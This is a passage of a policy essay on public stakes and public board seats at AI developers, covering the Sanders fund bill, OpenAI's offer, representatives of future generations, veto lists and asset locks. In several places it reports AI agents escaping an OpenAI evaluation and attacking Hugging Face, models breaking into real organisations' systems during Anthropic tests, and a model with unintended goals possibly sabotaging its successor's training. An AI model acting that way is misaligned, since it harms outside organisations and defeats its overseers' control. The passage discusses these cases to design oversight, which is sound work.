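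Commissioners would serve for five years. They could not own any interest in a covered company, or work for one during the two years before their appointment or the five years after leaving. The ban extends to chip makers and data centre owners, so it would prohibit a modern James Brooks from buying shares in a developer's supplier.

The commission would use its votes to put as many of its representatives as possible on each board. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. Because some other shareholders will not vote, someone with 50 percent of the votes can usually fill every seat up for election. The fund could therefore control the whole board of an ordinary company. With cumulative voting, it would get roughly half the seats.

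Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, whatever its charter or state law required. Shareholders could not sue them or the rest of the board for advancing these goals. This would remove Delaware law's obstacle to a public seat. In the earlier example of a model release, a representative could openly accept $20 million less profit to prevent $50 million of damage to outsiders.

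But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a representative could cite public safety to delay the release or fair competition to go ahead with it. The goals do not mention people in other countries or people not yet born, though public safety could cover both. Outsiders could not sue a representative who neglected the goals and would have to rely on the commission's published votes and an annual report on what its directors had done. The section on that report refers to commissioners who sit on company boards, which another section forbids, so the drafters may not have settled who these directors would be.

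### A dividend for every American

Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, after costs, on payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The source of the cash is unclear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and growing AI companies usually reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. If the companies paid the fund $350 billion a year in dividends, they would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would gradually lose its votes.

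The Sanders office adds that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no invested money to lose. But if share prices halved and did not recover, the $1,000 payments would halve too.

The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders released it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could still veto it. In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and promised to revive a different bill in January, one that would ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

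### OpenAI's smaller offer

OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. It would invest in a range of long-term assets, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described this and the company's other proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory".

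Sam Altman has privately discussed a more specific plan with Trump and two members of his cabinet, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. Each leading American developer would put 5 percent of its equity into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion in July and $62.5 billion in November, when investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). As of December, the plan was still a proposal.

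Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5 percent of six leading companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion. Here is what each plan could pay if it distributed 5 percent of its value a year:

| Stake | Estimated value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all large AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
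| 5 percent of six companies (Altman) | $800 billion | $118 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI alone | $62.5 billion | $9 |

Hill and Menke consider even the Sanders plan too small for the government's future needs and worry that Altman's fund would eventually spend all its capital. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which now contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

The difference in votes matters more for AI safety than the difference in money. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and his bill would give it the votes to try. Altman has presented his plan as a way to share the benefits. Even if the donated shares carried ordinary votes, a 5 percent stake would rarely decide the outcome of a shareholder vote.

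Companies have also made promises that don't depend on government. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund could receive another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline, if the board agrees. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and he pledged one SpaceX share to every child in America. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) put the cost of his pledge at about $10.7 billion. The shares would be valuable to the 73 million children who received them, but the children could hardly organise to influence a company.

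### Owning half of every competitor

A fund that owned half of every developer would have little reason to want them to compete. Suppose OpenAI could raise its profit by $500 million by cutting its prices, at a cost to Anthropic of $800 million. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the price cut and customers would benefit from it, but the fund would lose a net $150 million because it owns half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns more generally that a government presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation.

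But a common owner would have less reason to race. If OpenAI and Anthropic each skip six months of testing to take customers from the other, their gains may cancel out, leaving everyone with two less-tested models. Neither company wants to wait alone, but an owner of half of both could ask both to wait. This may be the best argument for giving one public body shares in every frontier developer.

The Sanders bill gives up much of this advantage. It forbids the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct or has the effect of doing so. A commission that made OpenAI and Anthropic postpone their releases together would risk breaking this rule. Sanders could add an exception for safety, but someone would then have to check that the companies were not using safety as an excuse to keep prices high.

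### A regulator that shares the profits

The government decides whether developers may release or export their products, so it may become a worse regulator if it also profits from them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that this is like a referee having "a personal stake in the teams". The comparison fits the government's current policy on chips. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a share, estimated at around 15 to 20 percent, of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. At 15 percent, it would earn $1.5 billion by approving $10 billion of sales.

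OpenAI's offer raises the same concern. Reports of the 5 percent stake appeared days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A week later, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before the release (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Nothing shows that the offer influenced the review, and the talks about a stake had begun more than a year earlier. But the public would have had more reason to trust the review if OpenAI had not been discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with the same government.

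One reply is that governments already profit from companies through taxes. The federal government collects 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable corporate profit. If it also owned 5 percent of the company, its total gain would be about 25 cents, and if it owned 50 percent, about 60 cents. The reply is therefore a good defence of Altman's plan, which would change the government's incentives only a little, but a poor defence of Sanders's.

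Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects to the Sanders plan on the grounds that a government with a large stake will not let the companies fail. The bill bars the commission from using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could find the money elsewhere. Fannie Mae's history suggests that a public stake is not the main cause of the problem. Before 2008, the government owned no shares in the company, yet investors lent to it at low interest rates because they correctly expected a rescue. A developer that millions of people and the armed forces relied on might receive the same treatment whoever owned it.

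### This year's voters and later generations

Under either plan, the shares would belong to Americans, but much of the harm from a bad decision could fall on other people. Return to the early release that earns an extra $20 million and does $50 million of damage. If the fund owns a fraction s of the company and its current beneficiaries suffer a fraction h of the damage, they gain from the early release when

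20s > 50h.

Suppose a release would earn a company $20 million and cause $50 million in damage. If the public owns half the company, its share of the gain is $10 million, so it profits from the release if it bears less than a fifth of the damage. If it owns 5 percent, it profits only if it bears less than a fiftieth. A larger public stake therefore makes the public a less reliable guardian of foreigners and future people, unless the people who control the votes disregard the financial gain.

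Dividends would make this harder. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 5 percent would cost it $350 billion and eventually cut every American's annual payment by about $50. Voters would notice a smaller cheque more easily than a slightly lower chance of disaster in 2060, and politicians know this. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* criticizes Altman's offer on the same grounds, as a way to give everyone an interest in AI companies' profits, though payments of perhaps $118 a year would make that interest fairly weak.

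Diversification could weaken this incentive further. Alaska's fund invests around the world, so residents' dividends do not depend mainly on how much oil the state pumps this year. A public AI fund could likewise sell its AI shares gradually and buy a broad range of other assets, as OpenAI suggested in April. Residents would then lose little when a regulator delayed a model, but the fund would also lose its votes in the AI companies. Sanders's fund keeps its shares, so it retains both its influence and a financial interest in high AI profits.

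Even without any dividend, a government appointee may want to move quickly. Trump has opposed regulating AI because he says it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and directors loyal to him would probably agree. Directors chosen by a president who shared Sanders's views might vote to slow down. The public's vote could therefore change sides every four years, even if the risks of a powerful model had not changed. Lower Saxony's directors at Volkswagen were elected politicians, with more reason to worry about jobs in their state than about children's lungs in California.

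Five-year terms would help, since a commissioner could outlast the president who appointed them. The Sanders bill also allows the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission uses the same words, and Trump dismissed two members in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds. The bill sets no fixed term for the directors the commission puts on company boards.

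A director who merely followed current opinion would not always favour faster AI development. In a poll reported by The National, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly. Voters and future generations may therefore want much the same thing at the moment. That agreement would be harder to maintain if slowing down meant a smaller cheque for voters, or if they came to believe that China was about to overtake the United States.

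## Who could fill a seat for the general public and future people

People who will be alive in 2100 cannot choose a director, tell one what they want or dismiss one who neglects them, whereas American voters can at least remove a president whose appointees serve them badly. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The nonexistent has no lobby." Bargaining tends to go badly for people who are absent. *Study suggests present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (2023) describes research by Marie van Treek and colleagues in which living negotiators served their own interests at future people's expense.

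Living people can vote, but they are too numerous and divided to instruct a director. Most will never read a safety report, and those who do will disagree about it. A seat for the public and future people therefore raises the question of who should choose its holder. Zwarthoed (2018) notes that representing future people also raises the question of how many representatives they should get.

### What makes someone a representative

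The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several ideas of representation in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. People authorise a representative by giving that person the right to act for them, as voters do on election day. A representative is accountable to people who can demand an explanation and remove the representative if the answer is poor. Pitkin thought both ideas were incomplete because neither describes what a representative should do between elections. Judging that conduct requires asking whether the representative acts in people's interests and responds to their wishes.

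Future people cannot authorise a director or hold one to account, but someone could still act in their interests. Courts already arrange this on a small scale. When a family disputes a trust that will benefit grandchildren not yet born, a judge can appoint a guardian to argue for them, and can replace a guardian who does the job badly. The judge chooses and supervises the guardian because the grandchildren cannot. The guardian's task is fairly simple because the grandchildren presumably want more money, but it is much harder to know how much risk people in 2100 would have wanted us to take with AI.

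Pitkin also discussed representation by resemblance, in which a body represents people by being like them. Lancaster University applies a version of this idea to companies, suggesting that they include leaders about 30 years younger than the average chief executive. These leaders would live to see more of the consequences. But a 28-year-old may want to build a career in the industry and will probably not be alive in 2100.

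There are at least five ways to fill the seat, and each relies on somebody else to do the choosing and supervising:

| Method | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Self-renewing trustees | The existing trustees | Usually the other trustees |
| Independent public body | The body's members | The same body, or a minister |
| Civil society nomination | Organisations on an approved list | Usually the same organisations |
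| Random selection | Nobody | Usually nobody, but terms are short |
| Ombudsman | A parliament or government | A parliament or government |

### Trustees and public bodies

Trustees who choose their own successors, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can keep an institution to its purpose for a long time. The Scott Trust has owned the British newspaper *The Guardian* since 1936 and exists to protect its independence. In December 2024, it agreed to sell *The Observer*, the Guardian's sister paper, to a much smaller company, even though journalists at both papers had gone on strike to stop the sale. The sale may have been the right decision, but neither the journalists nor the readers could replace the trust's board.

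The main weakness of self-renewing trustees is that they tend to choose people whose judgement resembles their own, so they can repeat a mistake for decades. Such a mistake would be harder to notice at an AI developer than at a newspaper, because readers can see a paper getting worse, while most of what happens inside an AI developer is hidden from the public.

An independent public body would bring in someone from outside. Britain uses this method at Channel 4, a state-owned broadcaster funded mainly by advertising. Ofcom, the communications regulator, chooses the company's non-executive directors, but the culture secretary has to approve them. In 2016, Ofcom proposed five people. The culture secretary approved four white men and rejected Althea Efunshile, a black woman who had been deputy chief executive of Arts Council England. The government approved her a year later, after much criticism.

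A minister with a veto can therefore undo much of the appointing body's independence. Senator Sanders's bill would give party leaders even more influence over who sat on its commission. A developer could ask a national academy of sciences to choose a director without any minister's approval. But the academy's members are scientists, some of whom may work for AI developers or hope to.

### Nomination by civil society groups

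Churches, unions, employers, environmental groups and others send members to the television council of ZDF, Germany's public broadcaster. A smaller administrative board supervises ZDF's management. In 2009, that board refused to extend the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, after conservative politicians opposed him. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state had too many places on ZDF's supervisory bodies, and limited them to a third of the seats.

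Civil society seats did not keep political parties out of ZDF. An AI developer would also have to decide which groups could nominate a director, and whoever wrote the list would largely determine which interests the directors represented. For example, patients' charities might want medical models released quickly, while unions might want to protect jobs. Consumers in France had no organisation to nominate their directors, and future people will never have one. AI safety groups may come closest to speaking for future people, but some of these groups' largest donors have invested in AI developers.

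A company could avoid the argument over the list by choosing respected outsiders itself, though this has gone badly at least twice. Google shut down an outside AI council one week after announcing it because of objections to some members (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. Nine of its eleven members resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The board had no vote on the drones, though its members could embarrass Axon by resigning.

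### Citizens chosen by lot

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the public far more power than a single board seat. A perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose rather than named beneficiaries, would hold a golden share in the developer. A committee would run the trust, with members either drawn by lot as a representative sample of the public or elected by the company's stakeholders.

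This golden share, unlike the American government's in US Steel, could outvote all the other shares combined, so the committee could presumably replace the whole board. That would solve the problem of the lone director who is always outvoted, but it would give control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to people who might have no experience of running one.

A small committee would also be a poor sample of the public. If 40 percent of people would accept a risky release, they would hold a majority on about a quarter of randomly chosen 11-person committees, but on less than 1 percent of randomly chosen 150-person panels. Many people also decline invitations to serve, and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject.

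Seger and colleagues offer an alternative that partly addresses this. A large group chosen by lot would elect the members of an oversight board from a list of expert candidates, so the public would judge whom to trust and the board would still have expertise. State governors, for example, could nominate the candidates, but they would then control whom the group could choose from.

People chosen by lot have no voters to please, and nobody can punish them for a bad decision. They also depend heavily on whoever briefs them. If the developer's staff wrote the only summary of a model's test results, a committee chosen this way might be independent of the company but not know enough to disagree with it.

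Citizens' panels usually only advise. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French people chosen largely by lot drew up climate policy proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected several, and his government weakened others. In early 2021, the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals. A committee that held a golden share could use its powers without a president's cooperation.

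A lottery can only pick living people, but they may care more about future generations than politicians assume. Researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults, asking some about their own views and others what they thought the average American believed. People cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much others did. Panel members who wanted to protect future people might therefore find more support than they expected.

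### Offices for future generations

Some reformers would create a public official to represent future people. Tremmel (2015) argues in *Parliaments and future generations* for a new branch of government beside the legislature, executive and courts. The World Future Council, a campaign group, wants an ombudsperson who would monitor lawmaking, object when laws neglected future generations and go to court if necessary. Such an official could nominate a company director or supervise every developer from outside. Israel, Hungary and Wales have tried offices of this kind, though for governments rather than companies.

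Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which gave him some power to delay it. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the office. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much power to interfere in their work.

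In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations. He could investigate complaints about the environment, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases. In 2012, a new constitution merged the separate ombudsmen into a single office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy, who generally has to persuade the chief ombudsman to use the office's powers. The government said the merger would simplify the system, but it was also weakening other checks on its power at the time.

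The same reorganisation cut short the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke European law, which requires data protection authorities to be independent. No such law protected the independence of the commissioner for future generations.

The Welsh office has lasted longer. Under a 2015 law, ministers appoint a commissioner to a seven-year term. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, and a body that rejects a recommendation has to publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019. He gave cost as a reason and said he would have rejected it on environmental grounds anyway, so Howe's influence on the decision is hard to judge.

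An ombudsman's main weakness is that the government or parliament it supervises can usually abolish it. An office's powers may also matter, since the Israeli and Hungarian offices could obstruct their governments, whereas the Welsh commissioner can only make its government explain itself. Three cases are too few to establish that strong offices tend to be abolished early, particularly as Hungary was rewriting its whole constitution. But a developer's shareholders might easily make the Knesset's complaint about a director who kept delaying releases.

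### A director for nature

In 2022, Faith in Nature, a small British maker of soap and shampoo, changed its constitution so that a director would represent nature, which cannot speak for itself. Brontie Ansell, a lawyer from the group Lawyers for Nature, was the first to act and vote on nature's behalf.

A director for future people would have the same problem as Ansell, who could not ask nature whether it preferred recycled plastic bottles or glass ones, which were heavier to transport. She had to rely on scientific evidence and her own judgement, and nature could not object if she was wrong.

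The seat also depends on the owners' goodwill. Shareholders in a British company can dismiss any director by a simple majority, and a three-quarters majority can change the company's constitution. Faith in Nature's customers buy its products partly because they care about the environment, so a director who represents nature may be good for sales. An AI developer's owners would find it harder to tolerate a director who wanted to postpone its most profitable model.

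### An experiment with imaginary future people

In an experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested whether someone told to speak for future people would do so, and whether anybody would listen. They put students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into groups of three and arranged the groups in sequences, with each group representing a generation.

A group had ten minutes to choose between option A, which paid it 3,600 yen, and option B, which paid 2,700. If it chose A, both options paid 900 yen less for every later group. Five groups would earn a total of 13,500 yen if they all chose B, and 9,000 if they all chose A. But each group earned more by choosing A, and later groups could not reward or punish it for its choice.

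In seven of the twelve sequences, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate for later groups. This person received no extra pay and still gained if the group chose A. Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) for groups without one.

The representatives also changed other people's minds. In their groups, 54 percent of the ordinary members ended up supporting B, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without a representative. However, about 30 percent of the representatives ended up supporting A, so asking people to speak for the future does not guarantee that they will keep doing so.

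*Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings of the same discussions. Groups considered a wider variety of ideas when they had a representative, but also when somebody opened the discussion from a neutral position. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better discussion, which a good chair could encourage without a special seat.

A larger experiment in Bangladesh was less encouraging. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a similar game with 504 people, half in the capital, Dhaka, and half in farming villages.

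| Groups choosing the sustainable option | With a representative | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 60 percent | 28 percent |
| Dhaka | 31 percent | 29 percent |
| Bangladeshi villages | 86 percent | 74 percent |

The representative made almost no difference in Dhaka, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. The published version, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), concludes that competitive societies need stronger measures. Unlike in the Japanese experiment, groups had only five minutes to talk, and representatives had to think about their own group as well as later ones, which might have weakened the effect.

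Other studies have found benefits of different sizes. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked some respondents in Taiwan to imagine themselves as future people, which made them 11 percent more likely to choose a carbon tax. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which a similar exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, each person took the next generation's point of view before making a decision alone. If that works reliably, a board could ask all its directors to do it.

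*Representatives of future generations as promoters of sustainability in corporate decision processes* (Bogacki and Letmathe, 2021) reports the experiment that most resembles a company board. Representatives increased investment on future people's behalf even when arguing for it lost them money, although the effect was larger when their pay rewarded them for doing so. A director who owned shares might therefore still be useful, but one who did not would probably be better.

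None of these laboratory games put participants under pressure close to that on a developer's board. The Japanese students were deciding about sums worth perhaps $30, and some may have chosen B because they thought their professors wanted them to. They could also see people from later groups in the waiting room, whereas nobody can meet the people of 2100. Groups knew what earlier groups in their sequence had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent. A representative in a group of three needs to persuade only one other person to have a majority, while a representative on a board of nine needs to persuade four.

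### When present patients and future people disagree

Suppose a new model would speed up the search for medicines. Releasing it this year instead of next would save 50,000 patients, but it would also slightly increase the chance of a catastrophe in 2060 that would kill a billion people. If every life counts equally, the developer should wait when the added risk, p, satisfies

p × 1,000,000,000 > 50,000,

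which means a risk of more than 1 in 20,000.

People alive in 2060 have little to gain from the early release, because they will have the medicines whether researchers find them this year or next. But a patient who is dying now may not live long enough to get them if they come a year later.

No test can measure such a small risk precisely. One expert might put it at 1 in 5,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the director's decision would depend on which expert they believed. The way a company fills the seat could then matter a great deal. A director nominated by patients' groups would have reason to trust the lower estimate, and an ombudsman for future generations the higher one. A citizens' panel would probably include people with seriously ill relatives, but it could not include future people.

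A director for "the public" could defend either decision, so it would be clearer to have one director argue only for future people, as a court-appointed guardian argues only for the unborn grandchildren. Someone else could speak for patients, and investors would probably support an early release anyway, but the full board would still have to make the decision.

A director for future people might also become too cautious. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost* suggests that people admire those who help future generations even when this leaves other living people worse off, so the director could win praise for a delay that harms patients.

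Sometimes the board can avoid the choice. Seger and colleagues point out that a drug discovery system that could also help someone design poisons does not need to be open to everyone. Approved researchers could use it under supervision, and anyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them. If misuse by outsiders was the main danger, this would save many of the 50,000 patients at much less risk. It would not help if the danger came from the model itself, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

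### Whose public

The director would also need to know which country's public to represent. Ofcom answers to British institutions and the Sanders commission would answer to American ones, but a developer's models can affect people everywhere. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, and the United Nations expects more than a third of humanity to live in Africa by 2100, so a director who considered only future Americans would ignore nearly everyone the job was meant to protect.

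People do seem to favour future members of their own group. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, divided 1,393 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The participants then played a one-person version of the Japanese game. They chose the sustainable option 58 percent of the time when it would help a future member of their own group, 49 percent when they didn't know that person's group, and 41 percent when it would help someone from the other group.

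Imada and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the study with nationality in place of taste in paintings. Their Japanese participants imagined that the future players were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality. No real money depended on these choices, but it would still be risky to assume that a panel of Americans who cared about the future would care equally about all future people.

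A worldwide lottery would be fairer. A random panel of 100 people would include about four Americans and about 35 people from India and China. Meta has already consulted the public on a nearly global scale, according to Seger and colleagues, so translation and travel need not rule out such a lottery. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The American government would probably not want the 17 or so panel members living in China to read a report on how a model could attack power stations, and export rules can restrict the technical information that companies share with foreigners.

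A developer could ask a global panel to decide general questions, such as how much extra risk is acceptable for faster medical progress, without showing it any secrets. A few directors with access to the test results could then judge whether particular models exceeded the panel's limits. The panel could not check those judgements without seeing the evidence.

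## What a public seat would need in order to change decisions and protect assets

Suppose an AI developer gives one of the seven seats on its board to a director who represents the public. However well it chooses her, her vote changes the result only when the other six directors split three to three.

### When one vote matters

If each of the other six members votes yes or no independently and at even odds, they can vote in 2^6 = 64 equally likely ways. They split three to three in 20 of these, so her vote decides the outcome 31 percent of the time.

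On a seven-member board, a lone public director never decides a vote if the other six always vote together. On a nine-member board with two blocs of four, she decides every vote on which the blocs disagree, as the neutral member does on German coal and steel boards. An AI developer's board is probably closer to the first case, because its directors hear from the same executives and will often lean the same way. Even if the other six directors vote independently, each with an 80 percent chance of supporting a release, the public director decides only 8 percent of votes.

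The table shows how this changes on a seven-member board if there are more public directors and they vote together.

| Public directors | Votes they decide if the others are evenly divided | Votes they decide if the others lean 80 percent one way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 percent | 8 percent |
| 2 | 63 percent | 26 percent |
| 3 | 88 percent | 59 percent |
| 4 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

A director can also persuade her colleagues, as some students who spoke for later generations did in the Japanese experiment. But she cannot persuade or outvote them on a question that never reaches the board. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's directors discussed whether to continue the evaluation on June 27, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

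### Information and staff

Volkswagen's worker and state directors had enough votes to save the chief executive, but they apparently did not know about the software in the company's cars. A director at an AI developer could easily learn of a danger too late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. While only employees are using a model with unintended goals, it might even interfere with the training of its successor.

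Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their job, but a director has to know which records to ask for. A charter could require the company to send her safety test results when executives receive them and to tell her about serious incidents within three days. Under that rule, an OpenAI director would have heard about the June 27 warning by June 30.

The director in the public seat would also need help reading what she received. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. At five minutes per transcript, one director would need about six years of full-time work to read them all.

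The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack had a similar problem. They spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A public director would therefore need technical staff the executives could not dismiss. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

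### A list of reserved matters

A director whose consent is required for a reserved matter can block it, however the rest of the board votes. The block is permanent if the director has an absolute veto, but a delaying veto lasts only for a fixed period, after which the board may proceed.

A mistaken delay costs a few months, while a mistaken absolute veto could keep a useful medical model from patients permanently. But a delay may do no good if the company wastes the time and then does something it cannot undo. It therefore makes sense to keep absolute vetoes mainly for decisions that are hard to reverse. A list for an AI developer might look like this:

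| Reserved matter | Power | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that passes a stated danger threshold | Delay of up to 90 days | The company can usually withdraw access later |
| Using such a model inside the company | Delay of up to 30 days | Harm can begin before release |
| Restarting a test from which AI agents have escaped | Delay until an outsider has reviewed the cause | The agents may escape again |
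| Publishing a model's weights or transferring them to another company | Absolute veto | Nobody can recall every copy |
| A merger, a sale of control or an exclusive licence to the main models | Absolute veto | A new owner could end the other safeguards |
| Changing the company's purpose | Absolute veto | Every later decision would follow the new purpose |
| Changing this list, the size of the board or the rules for the seat | Absolute veto | The majority could otherwise remove the director's power |

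The wording of the consent requirement would matter a great deal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly. If every update needed consent, the director would receive about 50 requests a year. If only "new models" needed it, the company could avoid the requirement by calling a new model an update. Ball adds that some rules based on a model's characteristics failed to cover reasoning models, which developers introduced after the rules were written.

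A measured ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, would be a better trigger for requiring consent than a model's size or name. Somebody outside the company should run the test, or the executives will in effect decide when they need consent. The list should also treat a "limited preview" for selected customers as a release, because a few hundred large customers could still do a lot of harm.

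### Publishing dissent and keeping the seat

Directors normally have to keep the board's discussions secret, but American securities rules make an exception when a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates. The company must promptly disclose this and publish any letter she wrote about it. A director of a listed developer could therefore warn the public by resigning, though she would lose her vote and her access to information.

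A charter could instead let her publish her dissent and keep her seat. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company may withhold the contents of a decision record for a stated reason and period, but may never hide that the record exists. Under a similar rule, she could disclose that she opposed a release because the cyberattack tests were incomplete, without explaining how to carry out an attack. A listed company would have to give this news to all investors at once, since it might move the share price.

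A public director would have much less freedom if the company had to approve her statements. The evaluator METR accepted such a condition for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. That may have been reasonable in exchange for access, but a public director would already have a right to see the evidence.

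She also needs protection from retaliation. Only the body that appointed her should be able to remove her, and only for serious misconduct. A single long term, like the Yugoslav social attorney's, would also help. But the majority could still weaken her by enlarging the board. In the example where the other directors lean 80 percent one way, three public directors on a board of seven decide 59 percent of votes. If the company adds four ordinary directors, the public directors decide only 20 percent.

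### Locking up the assets

None of these powers entitles the public to the company's money. A community interest company, a legal form that Britain introduced in 2005 for businesses that serve a community, can protect assets without giving the public votes.

Such a company has an asset lock. It can sell property at full market value, but it can give it away or sell it for less only to another body with a lock, such as a charity, or for the community's benefit. If the company closes, shareholders get back what they originally paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another locked body. A company that may pay dividends to private investors can pay them no more than 35 percent of its distributable profits. A public regulator can enforce the rules and, in serious cases, remove directors.

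The rules would be drastic at an AI developer. If investors had paid $50 billion for shares in a company that later closed with $500 billion left after its debts, they would get back their $50 billion and the community would receive the other $450 billion. Few investors would fund a risky company on those terms, which is presumably why OpenAI gave up its milder cap on profits. The lock would be easier to introduce for part of a company, such as a charity's stake or a public fund. Mondragon's collective reserves work similarly, since departing members cannot take them.

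An asset lock also does little to make the company safer. It would allow a developer to sell a dangerous model to a reckless buyer at full price, and the community would keep the money but lose control of the model. The lock also does not stop a company from spending its surplus on pay, although the regulator can object if the pay is excessive.

Steward-ownership addresses the sale more directly. It separates control of a company from the right to its profits, and keeps control with people committed to the company's purpose. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, gave the Purpose Foundation a small share that carries a veto over a sale of the company. The owners continued to run Ecosia but gave up the right to take its profits or to profit from selling it. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent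 of the capital, while a separate trust holds nearly all the votes.

A veto over a sale has to cover more than shares. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival AI developer, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection's shareholders still owned the company, but Microsoft had most of the people who made it valuable. A veto over licences could block part of such a deal, but it could not stop the staff from leaving. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, most of the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

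### Outside checks without a seat

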